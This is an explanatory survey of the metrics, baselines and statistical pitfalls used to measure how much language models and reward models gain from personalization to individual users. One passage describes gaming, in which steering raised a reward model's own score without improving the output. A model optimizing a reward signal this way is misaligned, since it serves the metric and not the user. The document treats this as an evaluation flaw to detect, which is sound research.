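# Metrics for the personalization gain of language models adapted to individual users

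## What is measured, and against what baseline

Personalizing a language model means fitting its output to one user rather than to users in general. Chatbot developers usually ask many people which of two answers is better, pool the judgments, and train the model towards the kind of answer that the pool prefers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does not in its standard form account for differences between users, such as one person wanting two blunt sentences and another wanting a patient explanation. Researchers have since developed various methods for adapting a model to one person. They report the benefit as a personalization gain, which is the adapted model's score minus the score of a stated baseline on the same metric. The inputs to this calculation vary between studies, and a gain of ten points over one baseline can be a gain of two, or none, over another.

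### Ways of adapting a model to one user

The personalization method that takes the least computation puts information about the user into the prompt and leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. This information can be a written profile, such as "a retired nurse who likes plain language", or a few things the user wrote or chose earlier. A user's history soon becomes too long to include whole or takes too much computation to process, so *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for personalization, added a search step that picks out only the past items most relevant to the request.

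Other methods change the weights. A developer can fine-tune the whole model on one person's data, or train only a small add-on called an adapter. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah et al., 2025) argues that it is impractical to gather enough data, or to store even an adapter, for every user. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim et al., 2023) partly avoids this problem by training one model per preference, such as concise or friendly answers, instead of one per person. For each user, it then takes a weighted average of the weights of the models that match the user's declared preferences. The number of training runs grows with the number of preferences, not with the far larger number of combinations.

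A third family uses a reward model, which scores a response with a number meant to predict how much people, or one person, would like it. The simplest personal version is a separate reward model for each user, trained only on that user's choices. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found this to be a strong baseline on datasets with thousands of choices per user. Most people supply far fewer, so other methods share parts of the model across users. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, LoRe (low-rank reward modeling), in which all users share a small set of scoring functions and each user has only a short list of weights for those functions.

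A reward model writes nothing itself, so something has to connect it to the text that the user sees. One option is best-of-N sampling: Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, drew between 8 and 512 candidate summaries from a model, scored each one and kept the highest. Reward-guided decoding intervenes earlier, while the text is still coming out. At each step it takes the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks the one with the highest value of

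log-probability under the language model + λ × reward,

where λ sets how hard the reward pulls. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, regard this as a realistic option for large numbers of users, since everyone shares one language model and nobody waits for dozens of drafts. It has a known weakness, which is that the reward model must score unfinished sentences although it usually learned from finished answers.

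### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

Reward models learn from pairwise preference data. One record holds a user, a prompt, the response that the user chose and the response that the user turned down. To get from such records to a reward, the standard tool is a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

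P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the first is chosen. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward function r to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A population model has one r for all users, while a personalized model has a function r_u for each user u and can therefore represent two people who choose differently from the same pair.

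The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding five points to every reward in one user's model changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and an average of rewards over many users may mix scales with different zeros. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero for their model by shifting its rewards so that the human-written summaries scored zero on average. The formula also treats choice as partly random. Someone who mildly prefers A will sometimes pick B, and no reward model can reliably predict those picks.

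### Three comparisons for the same model

An invented user, Ana, has a personal reward model that correctly predicts 70% of her choices on pairs it did not see in training. Whether that is a lot depends on how well a baseline predicts the same choices. The unadapted baseline is the original model, with no user data and no further training. The population-tuned baseline is a single model trained on all users' pooled preference data and used for everyone. The wrong-user control tests another user's profile, reward model or adapted model on Ana.

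| Model that predicts Ana's choices | Accuracy | Gain of Ana's own model over it |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted baseline | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Population-tuned baseline | 0.68 | +0.02 |
| Another user's model (wrong-user control) | 0.67 | +0.03 |
| Ana's own model | 0.70 | – |

All three gains are correct, but they measure different things. Eight of the ten points over the original model come from training on anyone's preferences, because people share many of them, such as a dislike of rambling and wrong answers. The other two points are the gain over the population-tuned model. They disappear when another user's model replaces Ana's, so they count as user-specific gain. If the other user's model had also scored 0.70, those two points would need another explanation, such as longer training or more adjustable weights.

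The wrong-user control is not enough by itself either. Suppose Ana's model had learned from too few choices and scored 0.62 on her, while another user's model scored 0.55. The seven-point gap would show that Ana's model had learned something about her, but she would still be better off with the population-tuned model, which scored 0.68.

Eldagla and colleagues made all of these comparisons on 60 simulated users with deliberately conflicting tastes. The original reward model scored 0.48, a single model for everyone scored 0.52, and each user's own model scored 0.91, which was 0.33 higher than another user's model. When tastes differ this sharply and the method learns them, the gain is large against every baseline. When the same method was applied to real people's choices, a user's own model did about the same as another user's model.

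Methods that personalize through the prompt need the same check. In one LaMP task, a model writes an email subject line, which is scored by its word overlap with the line the person actually wrote. With no past emails in the prompt, the model tested by Salemi and colleagues scored 0.379. Adding one relevant email from the user's own history raised the score to 0.586, but adding a random email from anyone's history raised it to 0.473, so nearly half of the improvement did not require the user's own data. The rest is also hard to attribute to personalization, because the user's email was selected for relevance and the other was chosen at random. When both were chosen at random, the score was 0.486 with the user's own history and 0.473 with anyone's.

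The size of the gain matters most to someone who has to weigh it against a loss. Dong and colleagues found that fitting reward models to individual users could lower the models' scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax". A developer who thinks personalization gained Ana ten points might accept somewhat weaker handling of dangerous requests in return. If a population-tuned model would have gained eight of those points without becoming less safe, personalization added only two, and the developer could easily decide against it. A test with too few users can lead to the opposite mistake, missing a real benefit and making a harmless adaptation look pointless.

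### Four metrics and three kinds of error

Studies measure personalization gain over a baseline with four kinds of metric. Held-out preference accuracy, the metric in Ana's table, is the share of a user's unseen pairwise choices that a model predicts correctly. A per-user reward score is the average reward that a user's reward model assigns to the responses written for that user. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, human or machine, prefers the personalized response to the baseline's. It already includes the comparison with the baseline, so 50% means no gain. A profile-fit rating is a score, usually from a language model, for how well a response suits a written description of the user.

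Any of these measurements can mislead, and the remedy depends on the kind of error. Noise is random error that would change if someone repeated the test with other pairs, users, labels or random seeds. While tuning their method, Eldagla and colleagues found that changing only the random starting values moved accuracy by roughly 0.03 in either direction, whereas the settings they wanted to compare differed by about 0.001. A two-point gain from a single run of such a model could therefore be due to chance. More runs and more data reduce this kind of error, as does starting every configuration from the same values, which is what Eldagla and colleagues did.

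Gaming means raising the score without serving the user better, whether or not anyone intends it. Rezk and colleagues steered a language model with various reward models, then used each reward model to compare its own steered text with the unsteered text. One of them, a non-personalized model called GenARM, scored the steered text higher in 100% of cases at one model size. The task was to write titles for research papers, and the steered titles had slightly less word overlap with the real titles than the unsteered ones did (43.3 against 44.9). Steering had raised the reward score without bringing the titles closer to what the authors wrote. Scoring outputs with the same model or signal that helped produce them is circular evaluation, and it hides this kind of failure.

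Inflation is a systematic overstatement of the gain, and more data does not remove it. It can come from gaming or from faulty data. Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the published code for LoRe that stored each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered held-out accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the original reward model. Ten times as many pairs would have carried the same brackets and produced the same 0.98 with smaller error bars. But a population-tuned baseline trained on the same files should have learned to use the punctuation too, and the apparent gain over it would have been close to zero.

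### The data

Six datasets recur in this research. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment. Both datasets contain real people's reactions to chatbot answers. Reddit TL;DR comes from the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, P-SOUPS comes from Jang and colleagues, and PersonalLLM and LaMP come from the papers of the same names.

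| Dataset | Users | Real or simulated | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers, born in 75 countries | Real | 8,011 conversations with 21 models; median of 19 comparisons per person |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Real | 233,319 comparisons; median of 67 per person |
| Reddit TL;DR | Hired labelers | Real | 64,832 comparisons of summaries |
| P-SOUPS | Eight combinations of six opposed preferences | Simulated with GPT-4 | About 10,000 prompts |
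| PersonalLLM | Any number, as mixtures of ten reward models | Simulated | 10,402 prompts with eight responses each |
| LaMP | Authors, reviewers, movie taggers, email and tweet writers | Real | Seven tasks |

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, with encouragement to discuss values and controversial issues, and rated each answer on a slider, recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Researchers convert these ratings into pairwise preferences. Zhang and colleagues argue that the answers were too similar to reveal people's differences. They took PRISM's prompts, had a language model pick whichever answer better fitted a given set of values, such as traditional or secular ones, and fine-tuned models on the picks. With PRISM's own answers, the tuned models beat the original about half the time. When the answers came from a model asked for four responses reflecting diverse values, win rates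 rose to around 70 to 90%. Community Alignment uses more varied answers of this kind. A small gain on PRISM may therefore reflect the similarity of the answers rather than agreement among people.

Reddit TL;DR has a different limit, which is that its labelers were trained to share a common standard of quality. Stiennon and colleagues taught them to judge as the researchers did, and reached 77% agreement. Later personalization studies treated the most active labelers as users with individual preferences. Dong and colleagues kept five of them and found that the majority choice matched each person's choices 81 to 87% of the time. They define the room for personalization as the gap between a non-personalized model's performance and a person's consistency with their own choices. They doubt that this consistency exceeds 0.9, a rough figure borrowed from survey reliability. If that figure is about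 right, even a perfect personalized model could beat a perfect model of the majority by only about 3 to 9 points.

The simulated datasets leave far more room for personalization by design. In P-SOUPS, GPT-4 acted as the annotator and followed one instruction at a time, such as to choose the response that an elementary school student could follow, or the one that only a PhD student in the field could. In the version used by Dong and colleagues, at least some users disagree on every pair of responses, and the simulated users never contradict themselves. In PersonalLLM, each user is a random set of weights over ten existing reward models, and the user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of the models' rewards. Zollo and colleagues state that they do not claim to represent human behavior with high fidelity. A large gain on either dataset is good evidence that a method can find individual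 preferences when they are strong and stable, but only data from people can show how strong and stable real preferences are.

In LaMP's tasks, a model must reproduce something a person did, such as the paper a researcher cited, the stars a reviewer gave, or the headline a journalist wrote. None of the tasks involve choosing between two chatbot answers. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) calls LaMP the standard testbed for prompt-based personalization, and reports roughly 5,000 to 20,000 users in the training set of each of the six tasks with freely available data. The average user history ranges from about 16 tweets to more than 180 product reviews. Most of this text is public, and Salemi and colleagues warn that language models may have been trained on some of it and could do worse on people whose writing they have never seen.

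## Accuracy in predicting a user's held-out choices

Of the four metrics, held-out preference accuracy takes the least work to compute, because it reuses choices users have already made and requires no new text or judgments. However, it measures only prediction, and a reward model that predicts choices well can still lead a language model to generate poor responses.

### From choices to a score

The researcher divides one user's choices into two parts and fits the user's reward model r_u on the first part. For each pair in the second part, the model scores both responses, and the prediction counts as correct if the chosen response has the higher reward:

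accuracy for user u = (held-out pairs with r_u(chosen) > r_u(rejected)) / (all held-out pairs of u).

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A language model can do the same task without producing rewards. It takes the prompt, both responses and some information about the user as input, and predicts which response the user will prefer. Researchers call a model used this way a judge.

If parts of one conversation appear in both the data used to learn about a user and the test data, a model can score well by remembering that conversation, without learning anything that applies to the next one. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, guarded against this in PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark drawn from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models. They put each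 user's conversations in order of time, used the first 50% to learn about the user and the next 20% to choose settings, and tested on the last 30%. The median Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark has seven pairs, which leaves about two for the test.

The benchmark excludes most of the original data. Ryan and colleagues dropped users with fewer than five pairs, which removed more than 10,000 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 users. They then had a language model discard questions on which reasonable people would not differ, such as requests for a translation. Finally, they had five language models judge every remaining pair and removed those on which all five agreed. The remaining pairs are hard and contestable, and accuracies between 50 and 75% are normal. Accuracy on this set is a poor guide to how often the same model would be right in everyday use. The last filter also lowers the scores of unadapted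 judges, since it mostly removes pairs that such judges usually get right.

### Seen users, unseen users and a handful of examples

A model can be tested on new pairs from users whose choices helped train it, or on pairs from users it has never seen. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) call success in the first case intra-user generalization and success in the second inter-user generalization. Inter-user generalization is closer to what a chatbot developer needs, because new people sign up every day. It is also harder, and a score on seen users does not measure it. Barreto and colleagues point out that variational preference learning, a well-known method that condenses a user's earlier choices into a short list of numbers, had been tested by its inventors only on seen users.

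An unseen user cannot be a complete stranger, or there would be nothing to personalize with. In few-shot adaptation, the new user supplies a small number of choices and the model adjusts to them before the test begins. Barreto and colleagues do this with the same division as LoRe, into shared scoring functions and personal weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, φ the shared functions, or features, and w_u the weights of user u. Training on many people's choices fixes φ. For a new user, only w_u remains to be found, which is an ordinary logistic regression and needs few examples. With ten choices from each of 500 new simulated users, the method predicted about 70% of their other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the same ten choices in the prompt, performed at about chance. Refitting only the last layer of a pooled reward model did not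 help either, which suggests that useful shared features come from training data that records who made each choice.

Few-shot accuracy for new users depends heavily on how many of their choices a method is given, so it means little when reported without that number. Dong and colleagues gave their methods 30, 100 or 300 pairs from each new user in PersonalLLM. One method, which trains a small network to learn from examples, came close to the accuracy of a reward model fitted to a user's full data. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using no personalization. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward model that writes a description of the user and a scoring rubric before it scores anything. On Chatbot Arena, it reached 59.8% accuracy with one earlier choice per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four.

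### Averaging over users or over pairs

A study of many users has to combine their accuracies into one number. Averaging over pairs gives the share of all held-out pairs predicted correctly, so users with more pairs have more influence. Averaging over users computes each user's accuracy first, then weights all users equally.

Accuracy averaged over pairs can differ greatly from accuracy averaged over users. Suppose one user supplies 910 pairs and nine others supply ten each. A model that predicts 80% of the first user's choices and 50% of everyone else's has an accuracy of 77% over pairs and 53% over users. A claim about what a user gains from personalization needs the average over users, because it estimates accuracy for the next person from this population rather than for the next pair. That average is noisier, however, because people with two or three test pairs count as much as people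 with a hundred.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues clustered PRISM's users into groups with similar preferences, from 18 samples in the smallest group to 930 in the largest, and averaged accuracy over groups. The 8-billion-parameter version of P-GenRM scored 65.3% averaged over pairs and 65.2% averaged over groups. A larger reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices fell from 63.4% to 60.6%. The personalized model's gain over the pooled one was therefore 1.9 points averaged over pairs and 4.6 averaged over groups, even though the predictions were the same. The pooled model learns most from the largest groups, so its drop is unsurprising when small groups count equally. A different clustering of users could give a different gap.

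### Room for personalization

The data limit the gain that any method can achieve. Barreto and colleagues explain this limit with a guessing game. Let p_u be the probability that user u chooses response A over response B, and p̄ the average of p_u over all users. A player who doesn't know the user's identity does best by guessing the more popular response, and is right with probability max(p̄, 1 − p̄). A player who does know it can guess the response that user is more likely to choose, and is right with probability max(p_u, 1 − p_u). Averaged over users, this second probability is at least as high as the first.

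In their example, 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B. If everyone always picks their favorite, the first player, who doesn't know the user, is right 51% of the time, and the second, who does, is always right. Knowing the user therefore adds 49 percentage points of accuracy. If people pick their favorite only 80% of the time, the first player is right about 51% of the time and the second 80%, so the benefit shrinks to 29 points. If everybody prefers A, the benefit is zero, however consistently they choose it.

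Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization by the same two limits, with a non-personalized model's accuracy as the lower limit and the user's own consistency as the upper limit. To compare datasets, they counted the pairs on which any user disagreed with the others and the pairs on which at least 30% of users differed from the majority. They also computed how often the majority's choice matched each user's own.

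| Dataset | Samples | Users | Any disagreement | At least 30% differ from majority | Majority matches user (lowest to highest user) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 53,000 | 6 | 100% | 98% | 0.51–0.59 | 1 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 179,000 | 5 | 49% | 27% | 0.81–0.87 | Unknown |
| PersonalLLM | 333,000 | 8 | 87% | 16% | 0.33–0.93 | 1 |

On P-SOUPS, nearly every pair splits the six simulated users three against three or four against two. A single answer can match at most four of the six users on those pairs, so a non-personalized model reaches only about 50 or 60% accuracy. The simulated users are perfectly consistent, so a personalized model could reach 100%, a gain of more than 40 points. On TL;DR, the five labelers agree unanimously on half the pairs and the majority choice already predicts each labeler well, so personalization has less to add.

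The results are consistent with the table. Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS, and across the study the accuracies of different methods differed by up to 36% where users disagreed strongly. On TL;DR, methods with and without personalization performed about equally, except for one that looked up a user's similar past choices and did worse. A method's gain on one of these datasets therefore depends at least as much on the dataset as on the method.

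PersonalLLM has few sharply contested pairs, but one of its eight simulated users agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled reward model predicted this user's preferences poorly. A separate reward model for the user recovered them, and a method that shares information across users recovered them only partly. Average accuracy hides most of this difference, because if only this user's accuracy rose, from 33% to 90%, the average over all eight would rise by about seven points.

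Researchers can also create more room for a personalization gain by choosing the test pairs. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for users. These models often agree with one another, so the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. This is a sensible way to test whether a method can detect differences between users, but the resulting gain does not apply to the discarded pairs, on which the models agreed more.

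### Asking the same person twice

The upper limit on accuracy depends on how often people would repeat their own choices, but preference datasets rarely include the repeated questions needed to measure this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured it directly in a study where people compared chatbot answers to their own past questions. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, when they had called it slightly better.

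A repeat rate of 68% does not mean that a perfect model would score 68%. Suppose that a person has a settled favorite in every pair, but picks the other response with probability e, independently each time. Two choices agree if both are true to the favorite or both are flipped, so

repeat rate = (1 − e)² + e².

A repeat rate of 0.68 gives e = 0.20, so a model that always predicted the person's favorite would be right for 80% of the choices. It would be more accurate than predicting from the person's own earlier choice, which may itself have been a slip. For strong preferences, where the repeat rate is 73.9%, the limit is about 85% if flips are independent. The paper compares its reward model's accuracy of 72.8% with the repeat rate instead, which makes the remaining room for improvement look small.

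Flips are unlikely to be spread so evenly. At the other extreme, a person could be certain about some pairs and completely indifferent about the rest. With a repeat rate of 0.68, that person would be indifferent about 64% of pairs, and even a perfect model would score only 68%. The best achievable accuracy for these ten people is therefore between 68 and 80%. The paper's reward model was right on 89% of the quarter of pairs about which it was most confident, which is some evidence that flips are uneven. These estimates are based on 75 comparisons, so the repeat rate has a standard error of at least five points.

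PRISM offers indirect evidence from more people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examines cases in PRISM where one participant rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such cases, about 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These are ratings of single responses, so they do not directly give a rate of flipped choices. But PRISM's pairs come from such ratings, and PersonalRewardBench accepts pairs whose ratings differ by as little as 10 points, so a 15-point change is enough to reverse some of them.

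People can be more consistent on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, not which one they liked, and their answers were stable when they saw the same pair again after a delay and in reverse order. Reversing the order is worth copying, because someone who habitually picks the left-hand response would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues make the related point that people can react in a regular way to surface features of wording. A personal reward model may learn such a habit and gain accuracy from it without learning anything the user would call a preference.

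Compared with these figures, the 0.9 that Dong and colleagues took as a likely maximum for human consistency seems high. TL;DR's labelers had training and a shared standard, so they may well have repeated their own choices more often than the participants in the memory study did. If the upper limit for them were 0.85, a perfect personalized model could beat the majority by at most four points for any of the five labelers, and could not beat it at all for some. The majority's score is probably inflated, because the majority seems to include the labeler's own vote. Even if five people chose at random, each would match the group's majority 69% of the time.

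### What inconsistent choices do to a gain

Inconsistency also changes the gain that a test reports below the limit. Let a be the share of a user's settled favorites that a model predicts, and let each recorded choice be flipped with probability e. The model gets credit when it names the favorite and the label is intact, and also when it names the wrong response and the label happens to be flipped:

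measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

If each label has probability e = 0.15 of being flipped, two models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would have measured accuracies of 71% and 64%, which reduces the gain from ten points to seven. The measured gain would be six points at e = 0.20 and zero at e = 0.50, where labels are pure chance. Adding test pairs does not correct this, because each new pair has the same risk of a flipped label. A researcher who has measured e by asking some questions twice can recover the true gain by dividing the measured gain by 1 − 2e.

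The formula assumes that flips are independent of the models' mistakes. But people probably flip most on close pairs, and a personalized and a pooled model probably disagree most on those pairs too. The shrinkage would then be stronger than the average e suggests. Filtering out close pairs helps. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on pairs where someone had called one response much better, so its accuracy applies only to such pairs.

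Simulated users avoid this problem because they never flip. Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters have a fixed like or dislike for each of 13 features, such as length or the number of adverbs, and always choose the response with the higher total. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), written rubrics determine which response is correct for each user. A language model that could read the rubrics chose correctly 98 to 99% of the time, while the best reward model reached 75.9%. The paper concludes, correctly for this dataset, that the gap of more than 20 points reflects the reward models' weakness and not noise in the data. If people with a flip rate of 0.20 had supplied the labels, the same two sets of predictions would have scored about 79 and 66%.

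Consistent choices make learning easier as well as testing. If a simulated user always picks the shorter answer, one pair that differs only in length is enough to reveal the preference. With a real person who flips 20% of the time, one pair indicates the wrong preference 20% of the time, the majority of three pairs 10% and the majority of five 6%. A personal model that must learn several tastes from ten choices will get some of them wrong, whereas a pooled model can average out the flips of thousands of people. A gain measured on simulated users therefore overestimates the gain for real people with the same tastes, because the personal model learned from cleaner data and because none of its correct predictions were marked wrong due to flips in the test choices.

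### How many pairs a comparison needs

Even with perfectly consistent users, a small test can miss a gain or invent one. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n independent pairs is

√(a(1 − a) / n).

For one user with 15 held-out pairs and 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 13 points. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 35% to 85%, so the model could be predicting this user's choices very well or doing worse than chance. With so few pairs per user, claims about which individuals gained from personalization are therefore rarely safe. Averaging over 60 such users would reduce the error to under two points, if their true accuracies were all the same.

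A gain is a difference between two models, and a good design tests both on the same pairs. Pairs on which the models agree then cancel out. Suppose that the models make different predictions on 20% of pairs and that the personalized one is three points better. It must be right on 11.5% of all pairs where the other is wrong, and wrong on 8.5% where the other is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

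n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,700 pairs.

The first bracket contains the standard constants for the 5% level and the 80% chance. Detecting a ten-point gain would take only about 150 pairs. If the researcher tested the two models on separate sets of pairs, with accuracies around 60%, detecting a three-point gain would take about 4,100 pairs for each model.

Detecting a gain takes more pairs when users choose inconsistently. At e = 0.15, a true gain of three points shows up as 2.1, but the models disagree as often as before, so the number of pairs needed rises from 1,700 to about 3,500.

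The calculation also assumes that all pairs are independent, but pairs from the same user are not. If personalization works for a user, it tends to work on most of that user's pairs. With k pairs per user and a correlation ρ between the results on one user's pairs, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For 15 pairs per user and a modest ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.7, so the requirement rises from 1,700 pairs to about 2,900, which takes nearly 200 users.

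Collecting more choices from the same people is a poor substitute for finding new people. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on how far the average error in a sample can stray from the average error in the population. With m users and n pairs each, the bound depends on

(variation between users + variation within users / n) / m.

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first does not change. Only adding users reduces both, and for a fixed total number of pairs the bound is smallest when each pair comes from a different user. A study of personalization cannot use only one pair per user, because each user must also supply the choices that the model adapts to. PRISM adds another kind of dependence, because four rated answers to one prompt make six pairs from only four ratings.

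### The gains of SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM

SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM have both been tested on PersonalRewardBench. SynthesizeMe, which Ryan and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, works entirely through the prompt. A language model guesses why the user made each earlier choice and keeps the explanations that help predict the user's other choices. It then writes a short description of the user and adds the most informative earlier choices as examples. A judge reads the description and examples before predicting new choices. P-GenRM goes further and trains the reward model itself, first on worked examples of such reasoning and then by reinforcement learning that rewards correct predictions and reasoning that covers the user's stated criteria.

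Ryan and colleagues report that SynthesizeMe improves accuracy by up to 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that P-GenRM improves average accuracy over the two datasets by 2.8 points for a model with 8 billion weights (8B) and 2.0 for one with 70 billion (70B). These four gains use three kinds of baseline. The 3.4-point gain is over an unadapted judge. The 4.4-point gain is over a judge already personalized with a running list of facts about the user; the gain over the unadapted judge is 5.3 points. P-GenRM's gains are over the best earlier personalized model, a reward model trained on data that included SynthesizeMe's descriptions. Both papers tested a population-tuned reward model, but neither uses one as the baseline for its headline gains.

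| Personalized model | Baseline | Gain on Chatbot Arena | Gain on PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe judge, 70B | Unadapted judge | +5.3 | +3.4 |
| SynthesizeMe judge, 70B | Population-tuned reward model | −9.5 | −5.7 |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe, 70B | Population-tuned reward model | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| P-GenRM, 8B | Reward model with SynthesizeMe | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| P-GenRM, 8B | Population-tuned reward model | +5.5 | +2.1 |
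| P-GenRM, 70B | Reward model with SynthesizeMe | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| P-GenRM, 70B | Population-tuned reward model | +2.3 | +2.8 |

The SynthesizeMe judge predicts users' choices more accurately than an unadapted judge, but much less accurately than a reward model that treats all users alike. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend training such a reward model first wherever there is enough data. SynthesizeMe is still useful when only a few of a user's choices are available and there is no pooled data to train on. Its gain over the unadapted judge may partly reflect tastes that most people share.

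Chatbot Arena is too small to settle differences of this size. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 284 pairs from 89 users. If two models disagree on 20% of those pairs, a gain must be about seven points or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 0.7-point improvement in the third row amounts to two more correct predictions. Ryan and colleagues report overlapping 95% intervals for the two judges behind the 4.4-point gain. That gain may still be real, because both judges saw the same pairs and a paired test would be more sensitive, but the evidence for it is not strong.

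PRISM has roughly ten times as many test pairs, judging by the width of its intervals, and the 3.4-point gain over the unadapted judge there is well beyond the margin of error. SynthesizeMe also improved accuracy on PRISM for all seven other models that Ryan and colleagues tested. On Chatbot Arena, it improved accuracy for five of the seven and lowered it by two points or less for the two strongest, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google had trained these two models on the public Chatbot Arena data, which would raise the baseline and leave less room for improvement.

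P-GenRM's gains over the population-tuned model on PRISM are about two and a half times their standard error, if the two models' errors are independent. On Chatbot Arena, the 5.5-point gain is about twice its standard error, and the larger model's 2.3-point gain is smaller than its standard error. These standard errors describe the spread over five runs of each model. They may not include variation from the choice of test users, in which case the real uncertainty is larger. P-GenRM probably predicts PRISM users' choices better than a pooled reward model does, by about two or three points before any correction for flipped labels.

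It is less clear whether those points come from knowing the user, because P-GenRM was also trained differently from the pooled model and, unlike that model, reasons at length before it scores. A wrong-user control like that of Eldagla and colleagues would help settle the question. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran a similar test, in which the 8B model scored responses using only the preferences of eight similar users. Its accuracy fell from 72.7 to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3 to 57.7% on PRISM, lower than the population-tuned model's accuracy on both.

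## How much of an accuracy gain is specific to the user

P-GenRM's accuracy gain of two or three points over a pooled reward model could come from information about the user or from better training, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. One way to find out is to build a reward model with a shared part and a personal part, then measure accuracy with and without the personal part. Eldagla and colleagues did this with a method they call Reward Basis Decomposition and found that the personal part added almost nothing to accuracy on real people's choices.

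### Separating shared and personal weights

Reward Basis Decomposition is a revision of LoRe, the low-rank method that Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LoRe*. Both methods start from an existing reward model, which they leave unchanged. For each prompt x and response y, this model produces an embedding e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. A matrix V converts the embedding into K scores, and the reward for user u is a weighted sum of those scores:

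r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

Users share V and differ only in their weights w_u, which in LoRe cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Reward Basis Decomposition splits the weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the user's deviation from it. Suppose that one score rises with the amount of detail in a response and another with its warmth, and that w̄ is (1.0, 0.5). If Ana's deviation is (−1.5, 0), her weights are (−0.5, 0.5). She likes warmth as much as the average user does, but detail counts against a response. The real scores have no such tidy meanings, because many different matrices V give exactly the same predictions.

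Training fits V, w̄ and all the deviations δ_u together to maximize the probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. Separate penalties keep the shared and personal parts small, and the personal penalty makes the deviations less likely to fit mistakes in a user's choices. Setting every δ_u to zero after training gives a population-tuned baseline with the same embeddings, V and training history, so any difference in accuracy must come from the deviations. Scoring Ana's pairs with another user's weights gives the wrong-user control.

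### Results on real people's choices

Eldagla and colleagues tested Reward Basis Decomposition on 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 English-language preference pairs. The original reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 3.0 points more. Setting all deviations to zero, which removes the information about individuals, changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, which is smaller than the variation of about 0.2 points between runs. A study that compared the method only with the unadapted baseline would have reported a three-point personalization gain, even though a model with no information about individuals achieves practically all of it.

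The results do not fit the explanations that the personal penalty was too strong or that the users supplied too few choices. Accuracy did not improve when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty entirely, or when they looked only at the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

They also fitted the shared parts on 140 users, then learned only a deviation for each of the other 60. This should favor personalization, because each deviation has to fit only one person.

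| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal deviation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 |
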